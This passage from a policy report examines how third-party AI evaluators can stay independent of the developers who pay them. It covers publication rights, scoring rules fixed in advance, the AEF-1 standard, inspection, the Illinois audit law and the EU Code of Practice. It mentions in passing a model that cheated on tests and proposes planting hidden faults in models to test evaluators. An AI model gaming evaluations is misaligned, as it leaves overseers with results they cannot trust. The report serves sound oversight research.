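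This suggests that separation at an AI evaluator would do more to prevent flattering reports than to encourage critical ones. Separation is also easier at a bank, which has thousands of employees and can give analysts their own managers and budget. At an evaluator with 20 staff, everyone will know which developer is paying for next year's salaries.

### The right to publish, and scoring rules fixed in advance

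A guaranteed right to publish prevents a developer from suppressing an honest report. Drug research shows how much readers can miss without one. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared what companies told the American drug regulator about 74 antidepressant trials with what journals published. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were published in line with the regulator's judgement. A doctor who read every published paper would have thought that almost all the trials had succeeded.

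*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. Developers would have a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for redactions, and any unresolved disagreement could appear beside the findings. Developers could remove information that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to someone else, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

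The exception for commercially sensitive information could make the rule ineffective, because a finding that a model's safeguards fail may well reduce the developer's sales. A contract could avoid this by listing what counts as commercially sensitive, such as source code and training methods, and stating that conclusions about risk do not.

The same paper mentions a possible exit clause that would let a developer block the findings but require it to let the evaluator disclose the review's purpose and dates. If developers blocked only bad reports, readers would soon assume that any blocked report was bad. Developers would therefore probably block some harmless reports too, or cite security each time.

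An evaluator with publication rights can still pick the scoring rule its client would prefer. Committing to the rule before testing would help. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their methods in advance, justify any later changes, and separate the results of planned tests from anything they explored afterwards. If an evaluator had committed, before testing GPT-5.6 Sol, to counting cheating as failure, its main result would have been 11.3 hours. It could still have reported the higher figures, but only as secondary results.

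Medical research suggests that such commitments can make a large difference. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Researchers began to register their main outcome in advance in 2000. Of the trials published before then, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things also changed, including the quality of ordinary treatment, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

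A plan cannot cover behaviour that nobody expected, and new models often behave unexpectedly. If the plan does not mention cheating, for example, the evaluator has to settle on a rule for it after seeing the data. The evaluator could describe the problem to an outside expert who doesn't know how each option would change the result, and let the expert choose the rule.

### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

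Several of these safeguards appear in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it. SecureBio's published practices show how the standard applies in an actual assessment.

| Part of AEF-1 | How SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access | SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters, discloses which versions it got, and tells readers if its access was inadequate |
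| Conflicts of interest | It accepts no funding that depends on results, gives developers no control over its work, and discloses funding and other relevant conflicts |
| Control of the analysis | It chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own public reports, which developers see in advance so that they can identify confidential business information |
| Methods and results | It describes the tests, the settings and how long it had access |
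| Sensitive information | Developers cannot redact results to hide poor performance, and SecureBio indicates whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions |

AEF-1 does not require evaluators to refuse developers' money, since SecureBio follows it and sometimes asks developers to cover costs. The forum's 2026 conditions for embedded work are stricter on this point. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they include having full editorial control and avoiding significant commercial ties to the developer. Accenture would struggle to meet the condition on commercial ties because it does other business with Anthropic.

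SecureBio keeps one set of test questions entirely private and compares models' scores on that set with their scores on the others. It also does not give developers the solutions to its other private tests, whereas OpenAI received most of the solutions to FrontierMath. When results are suitable for the public, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer cannot present SecureBio's findings out of context.

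A shared standard can also give evaluators more bargaining power. If only one evaluator insists on controlling its report, a developer can hire another, but if all the respected evaluators insist, the developer has to accept the condition or hire someone less credible. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms for this reason. But evaluators would lose much of this power if a large consultancy offered developers easier terms.

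SecureBio is the clearest case of an evaluator that has adopted AEF-1. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists people from METR, AVERI, Transluce and RAND as speakers due to appear at the forum's launch, but this does not show that their organisations had adopted the standard. SecureBio reports its own compliance and describes no outside inspection. It promises a time-stamped record of changes to its practices, which would let readers notice if it weakened a rule but would not reveal violations.

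### Inspecting the evaluators

Inspection helps enforce the other safeguards, because an evaluator that breaks its own rules risks exposure. The clearest evidence comes from the PCAOB, the American inspector of audit firms. Several countries, including China, refused to let it inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States.

Phillip Lamoreaux used these refusals as a natural experiment in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), comparing foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Before inspections began, the two groups did equally good work by his measures. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits.

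Inspection seems to have improved audits even though clients in both groups still chose and paid their auditors. In the honesty condition, it raised d, the chance of exposure, and did not change q, the risk of losing the client. However, governments did not decide at random whether to admit inspectors, so other differences between the countries could have affected the results. The PCAOB can also fine an audit firm or bar it from the market, which an inspector appointed by AI evaluators could not do unless a law allowed it.

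Inspection can also drive out weak firms. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small American auditors stopped auditing listed companies after Congress created the PCAOB. The firms that left had generally done poorer work than those that stayed, and the departing firms' clients got stricter audits from new auditors. AI evaluation could not withstand losing nearly as many organisations, so an inspector might have to give new evaluators time to correct their faults. Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar, with deadlines for fixing minor problems and a pause in new assignments for serious ones.

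Firms can undermine inspections by hiring the inspector's former staff. The accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some of its staff then improved the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on internal training exams. An inspector of AI evaluators would therefore need cooling-off rules for its own employees and would have to keep secret which reports it planned to inspect.

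Re-examining an old report may not reveal bias if several scoring rules were defensible. Kalkar and colleagues suggest adding simulated cases to evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which cases are tests. For AI, a government institute could train a model with a known hidden fault and ask a developer to submit the model as its own. If an evaluator found the fault less often when it believed a large client had built the model, that would be strong evidence of bias. The test would be hard to repeat because there are few developers and evaluators know their models well.

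### What Illinois will require

Laws can make some of these safeguards compulsory. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party*, report that the governor of Illinois signed the state's bill, SB 315, on 6 July. It covers developers of frontier models with yearly revenue above $500 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these terms for the yearly audits, which begin in January 2028:

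| Issue | What the act provides |
|---|---|
| Selection | The developer hires the auditor, who must have relevant expertise |
| Fees | The developer may pay, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| Conflicts among staff | The report must disclose them and explain how the auditor manages conflicts |
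| Access | The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require on-site review |
| Publication | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it |

The act bars auditors from having a financial interest, but it does not define the term and expressly permits fees. Kalkar and colleagues summarise this rule as a requirement that auditors be "financially independent", a phrase that the act does not use and that may make the rule sound stronger than it is. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would be ineligible, but one that got 90% of its income from the developer could probably still do the audit, because the audit provision sets no revenue cap. The provision also does not require rotation or ban the auditor from selling the developer advice.

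Individual auditors face a looser rule than their firms. The report must disclose their conflicts, but the act doesn't explicitly require them to step aside. The lead auditor must also sign the report. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013) found that British audits became stricter after Britain introduced a similar requirement. Later research on a rule requiring American firms to name the partner in charge found little effect.

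The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, including the duty to follow a safety framework that the developer itself writes. A strict auditor could therefore give a good report to a company that promised very little and kept its promise, much as the certifiers of Pacific hake could apply a weak rule correctly.

Developers also decide what to redact before publication. They may redact only what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and they must normally describe and justify what they removed. State officials can ask for the report, but the act lets the developer redact the officials' copy on the same grounds. The act gives an auditor who thinks a redaction is misleading no clear right to publish the missing finding.

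### What Europe means by independent

The European Union's Code of Practice describes one way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. It calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test models that could pose large-scale risks. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. Because the developer does the searching, it still chooses its evaluator.

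*Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can comply with the AI Act without signing the Code. Meta refused to sign it when it came out. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to request information from developers and test their models itself, so it can check an evaluator's conclusions.

The EU has been slower to define evaluator independence. In June 2026, almost a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to advise the AI Office on independence and qualification requirements at a workshop planned for July. A detailed definition could do more than the Illinois act if it covered fee dependence and sales of other services. If it only barred shareholdings and bonuses for good results, it would not address an evaluator's incentive to please a developer in the hope of another contract.

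### A market for strict auditors or lenient ones

Compulsory audits give evaluators some power that they lack today. A developer can currently cancel an evaluation without telling anyone, but in Illinois a missing report would be a visible breach of the law. The auditor also has a legal right to necessary materials, so it does not have to rely on the developer's goodwill for each document. And because every large developer has to buy an audit, an auditor that refuses one client is less likely to be left without work.

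Developers may look for an easy pass, as Gujarat's factories did. Car owners are in the same position when the law requires an emissions test. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues found that testing stations in New York State passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby. A station that failed a car was also more likely to lose its owner to another station. Owners had little reason to care whether the test was accurate, since other people breathed most of the fumes.

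The market for AI audits will also be small. If six developers each paid $1 million a year, the total of $6 million would not support many specialised auditors. A consultancy could sell audits at a loss and make up the difference by selling the same developers other services. A nonprofit that refused to sell advice could not match its prices without a subsidy from donors.

Illinois could make it harder for developers to switch to a more lenient auditor by adopting a rule that applies to companies listed in the United States. When a listed company changes auditors, it must announce this within four business days and report any recent disagreements with the old auditor, which then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. The Illinois audit provision has no equivalent, so a developer could replace an auditor halfway through a difficult review and publish only the new auditor's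 report.

Other laws may increase the demand for lenient assessments. Kalkar and colleagues note that companies that pass an assessment under Connecticut's pilot can use it as supporting evidence in civil cases. That gives them a good reason to seek a favourable verdict, even an inaccurate one. Ohio's proposed licence, by contrast, would let the state remove an evaluator that had lost its independence.

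A draft federal law would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits unless they had committed wilful misconduct. This would help an evaluator that softened its reports for fear of being sued by a developer. But the threat of lawsuits may have kept American auditors careful with their largest clients, and the law would remove much of that threat for evaluators. It would also protect most evaluators with a sincere bias, since they would almost never be guilty of wilful misconduct. Brundage and colleagues favour narrower protection that covers good-faith work, depends on following good practice and avoids a gap in liability. A law could meet those conditions by blocking developers' lawsuits over honest findings while still letting people harmed by a negligent evaluation sue.
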